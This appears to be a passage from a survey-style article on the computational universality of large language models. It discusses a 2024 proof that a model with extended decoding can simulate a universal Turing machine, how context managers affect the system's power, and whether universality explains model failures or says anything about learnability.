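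Cui and colleagues argue that the context manager affects the power of the whole system more than the transformer does. In their comparison, they keep the model's size fixed and change only the manager.

| What the context manager does | What the whole system can do |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary when the window is full | No more than a Turing machine with a constant amount of memory |
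| Reads from the front and appends one symbol per step | As much as a Turing machine with memory proportional to the input |
| Reads from the front and appends up to two symbols per step | As much as any Turing machine |
| Reads and writes an external dictionary | As much as any Turing machine |

In their short proof for summaries, Cui and colleagues simulate the system with a machine that reads the input once, from left to right. The machine stores the contents of the window, plus some scratch space for working out the model's next token. When the window is full, the machine replaces the contents with the summary and continues reading. It never returns to text it has summarized, so it needs no more memory for a billion tokens than for a thousand. A larger model needs more scratch space, and the number of states in the equivalent finite automaton grows exponentially with that space, but the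 number is fixed for any one model.

The loop in the 2024 scheme avoids this limit by keeping a queue. To stop such a manager from doing the computing itself, Cui and colleagues allow it only a constant number of internal states, simple storage such as queues, and a few fixed operations such as appending a token or shifting the window. This restriction may be too loose as worded. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* relies on the fact that a finite automaton with a queue is already universal, so a manager with these resources could run any algorithm without a model if its actions could depend on the tokens it read. The 2024 loop can't do this because it treats all symbols alike, apart from checking for the halt symbols. If we replaced Gemini with a model that always outputs the letter a, the loop would fill the string with a's forever.

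A Turing machine also divides the work between its rules and its tape. U15,2 needs its table of rules to change the tape, but without the tape it is a finite automaton with 15 states. The objection is right that Gemini's weights are not universal by themselves, but no processor is universal without memory. In a talk in spring 2026, Schuurmans accepted that a transformer alone can't be a universal computer because its inputs and outputs are bounded. IMSI, the mathematics institute that hosted the talk, reports this in *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

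The word "unaided" in the 2024 paper is harder to defend. Synced (2024), an AI news site, reported the claim as universal computation "without any external adjustments or modifications to model weights". The weights were unchanged, but the procedure for feeding text to the model was new, and the simulation doesn't work without it. Schuurmans (2024), in *Computing and Planning with Large Generative Models*, the abstract of a talk that October, went further and described language models as provably universal "in natural deployments". Chatbots don't normally read a conversation two symbols at a time and add each reply to the end of the conversation. A coding assistant that only summarizes old text belongs in the first row of the table.

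### What counts as the same model

Some universality proofs use a larger model for longer inputs. Cui and colleagues compare these proofs to results about logic circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so an algorithm that works for every length of input corresponds to a series of ever larger circuits, none of which is universal by itself.

One of their examples is a 2025 proof by Qiu and colleagues that a single transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. This sounds very close to the 2024 result, but the proof makes two assumptions that the 2024 paper avoids. It assumes that the window can hold the input and every token generated so far, and that the numbers inside the network become more precise as the text gets longer. The precision grows only with the logarithm of the length, so going from a million tokens to a billion raises it by about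 half, but no fixed precision is enough for every input.

Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023) inspired the survey by Cui and colleagues, but differs from it on whether a transformer with a longer window or higher precision is still the same model. Akhlaghpour first argued that transformers can't be universal because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them, but had withdrawn this argument by October 2024 after learning that a transformer has no inherent maximum window. The same weights can process a sequence of any length, although the model may perform badly on texts much longer than those it was trained on. Akhlaghpour also accepts growing precision, as long as it stays finite, and compares it to moving a program to a computer with more memory. Cui and colleagues consider a model with a longer window or higher precision to be a different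 model.

Akhlaghpour nonetheless finds that five of the sixteen papers examined in the revised post wrongly claim universality for their models. Eight, including one of those five, present universal models that differ from transformers in critical ways. Akhlaghpour concludes that, as of October 2024, nobody had shown an ordinary transformer to be universal without add-ons or changes to its essential properties.

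If Akhlaghpour is right about windows, the argument that a language model is a finite automaton applies to deployed models, which have a fixed window and precision, but not to the transformer as a mathematical object. The 2024 proof works on either view, because every call to the model is about equally short and nothing inside the model has to grow. Whether the proof meets Akhlaghpour's standard depends on whether the decoding procedure is an essential property of a transformer. There is a good case that it isn't, because the network only turns text into probabilities, and a separate procedure always has to use them to produce output.

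### Whether looking up rules is computing

Even if the loop is only memory, the model's share of the work looks small, because at each call it only looks up a rule in its prompt and copies the answer. This doesn't require working out what the rule is for or what U15,2 is computing.

Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer can do such a lookup. Two attention heads identify the two input symbols. The layer has one unit for every possible pair of symbols, and only the unit for the current pair switches on. The output layer connects each unit to the right answer. With the alphabet from the 2024 proof, the layer would need 68,644 units.

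The best reply is that a processor works the same way. It has a small, fixed set of instructions and carries out whichever one comes next, whatever the program is for. Complicated behaviour comes from applying simple rules many times to a large memory. In a 2026 blog post about what it calls the Associative Turing Machine, the Poggio Lab at MIT makes the related argument that the main components of a transformer, used as associative memory, are theoretically equivalent to the logic gates and memory of a classical computer. Associative memory finds an item by its content, as a model does when it looks up a rule, rather than by the numerical address that ordinary computer memory uses.

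This reply answers the objection, but it also makes the result less impressive. If looking up rules is enough, universality doesn't distinguish Gemini from a 4-gram model. In the simulation, Gemini's knowledge of language and the world only helps it follow the prompt. If somebody translated a chess program into an input for U15,2 and ran it on Gemini, the system would eventually choose the same moves as a laptop running that program, but all the chess knowledge it used would come from the input.

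One writer in an online forum cited the 2024 paper as evidence that language models are general, because it extends earlier results about the transformer architecture to actual language models. This is fair if "general" means able to run any program that somebody supplies, but the paper is not evidence that a model can deal with an unfamiliar problem when nobody has supplied a program.

### Whether failures are failures of prompting

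Lewandowski and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from universality. They list published findings that language models cannot plan, reason logically or mathematically, or correct their own mistakes without outside feedback. They argue that because the models are universal computers, these failures "cannot properly be attributed to inherent computational limitations". Every computable behaviour has some prompt that produces it, so in principle a failure means that nobody has found the right prompt.

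They use "programmability" to mean how easy it is to find a suitable prompt. In their view, training improves programmability but adds no computational power. Fine-tuning does some of the prompt-writing that users would otherwise do, and reasoning models learn to search for better prompts on their own. Schuurmans had made a milder version of the claim in the 2025 talk, saying that having formal and informal computation in the same model doesn't change what is computable but offers new ways to get the behaviour we want.

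The stronger argument has a gap, because the theorem and the failures involve different decoding procedures. The theorem is about extended decoding, in which the memory string can grow without limit. The critics mostly tested models with ordinary decoding and a fixed window, where strict limits do apply. Small puzzles probably don't come close enough to those limits for them to explain a model's failures, but the theorem doesn't rule out that explanation.

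The theorem guarantees that a prompt for planning exists, but somebody would have to write a planning program, translate it into the input format of U15,2 and put it in the memory string with the problem. Anyone who can do that could run the program on a laptop instead. A model that can't plan lacks only the right prompt in the same sense that a new laptop that can't translate Finnish lacks only the right software. Both claims are true, but they leave open how hard the prompt or the software is to write.

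Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable prompt may be long and have little structure, and that automated methods have trouble finding such prompts. They cite their own search for the Llama prompt as a sign that finding one can be feasible. But in that search they could check results against a complete list of correct answers, and no such list exists for planning problems. Universality also makes checking harder, because no general method can tell, for every run of a universal system, whether it will finish.

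A correct program would still take an enormous amount of computation to run this way. According to IMSI, Llama's system prompt is 13,000 tokens long. With the prompt repeated at every call, a single right move on a string of 100 triples would need nearly 13 billion tokens of input, although a provider could process the unchanging prompt once and reuse the result. Li and Wang call even much faster simulations impractical. Lewandowski and colleagues agree that computational complexity limits what anyone can get from a model in practice.

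Some failures also have identifiable causes other than the wording of the request. Boman (2026), in *Understanding LLM Failures*, describes a language model as a Turing machine with several tapes, including one each for characters, tokens, weights and output text, to trace errors to particular stages. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word because the tokens it receives hide the individual letters. According to Boman, asking a model to reason step by step helps because it moves some of the computation onto the output tape. Lewandowski and colleagues could reply that this is the kind of better prompt they have in mind, but such a prompt still works around a real limitation in how the model receives text.

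### Whether a model can learn the computation

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of argument that language models will never produce human-level language. The universality proof is directly relevant to only one of them.

| Sceptical claim | What universality implies |
|---|---|
| No Turing machine can produce human-level language | Nothing, because the system can do no more than a Turing machine |
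| A Turing machine could do it, but would take far too long | Nothing, because universality sets no limit on time |
| A language model can't learn to do it from a feasible amount of data | Nothing, because the program comes from outside |
| A language model can't represent the computation | The claim fails under extended decoding, if a Turing machine can do the computation |
| Producing language isn't a computational process | Nothing |

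Even the fourth answer depends on the decoder. Guerzhoy's example, that a K-gram model with a fixed K can't add two arbitrarily large integers, is right for ordinary decoding. But under extended decoding, a 4-gram model can run a program that adds them.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are claims about learnability, even when they sound stronger. Yann LeCun, for instance, has argued that human-level language requires a model of the world, which language models lack. A large enough network could probably represent a world model, so the question is whether training on text would produce one. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that neither GPT-2 nor any other pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 appeared to refute them the same year. GPT-2 may well have been universal in the sense of the 2024 proof too, but knowing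 this would not have helped anyone predict that GPT-3 would learn arithmetic.

Sceptics have also stretched general theorems too far. Van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that systems like language models cannot feasibly learn human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy objects that their proof shows only that some functions are unlearnable, not that human language is one of them. Lewandowski and colleagues overreach in the opposite direction by using the existence of a prompt to explain particular failures. Cui and colleagues ask theorists to state results in terms of resources and learnability, because universality alone doesn't show that a model can learn a solution or use it reliably.

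Schuurmans's recent work is about these limits. In the abstract of his 2025 talk, he warns that post-training, the further training that makes a model easier to direct, faces "severe computational limits". One example from his 2026 talk is Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. A language model can explain the algorithm fluently and accurately, but if it has to carry it out, it must make a mistake once the network is large enough. Schuurmans called this the difference between knowing of something and knowing how to do it.

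One cause is the fixed amount of computation that a transformer performs for each token. Finding the best first move on a route through a network takes more computation as the network grows, so a model that has to name the move immediately can't always work it out. Training it on correct first moves then teaches it to produce moves that are plausible but may be wrong. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation, but the steps have to come in a usable order. In experiments on logic problems, models trained on demonstrations with correctly ordered steps reached about 90 percent accuracy, while models trained on the same kind of correct steps in scrambled order did no better than chance.

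Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, avoids the problem of badly ordered demonstrations. But Schuurmans argued that the usual methods eventually settle on a single way of responding, which may be wrong, and that the expected time to find the best one is unbounded. Adding randomness widens the search but doesn't direct it towards the right answer. According to IMSI's account, more data and better prompts won't fix every shortcoming, which is hard to reconcile with blaming failures on prompting.

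Schuurmans speculated that models may need to learn to reuse memory as classical algorithms do. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning uses new memory with every token. The 2024 construction in effect reuses memory, since nearly every symbol it appends is an updated copy of one leaving the context window. But Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini designed that scheme by hand and wrote it into the prompt, so the model did not have to discover it.
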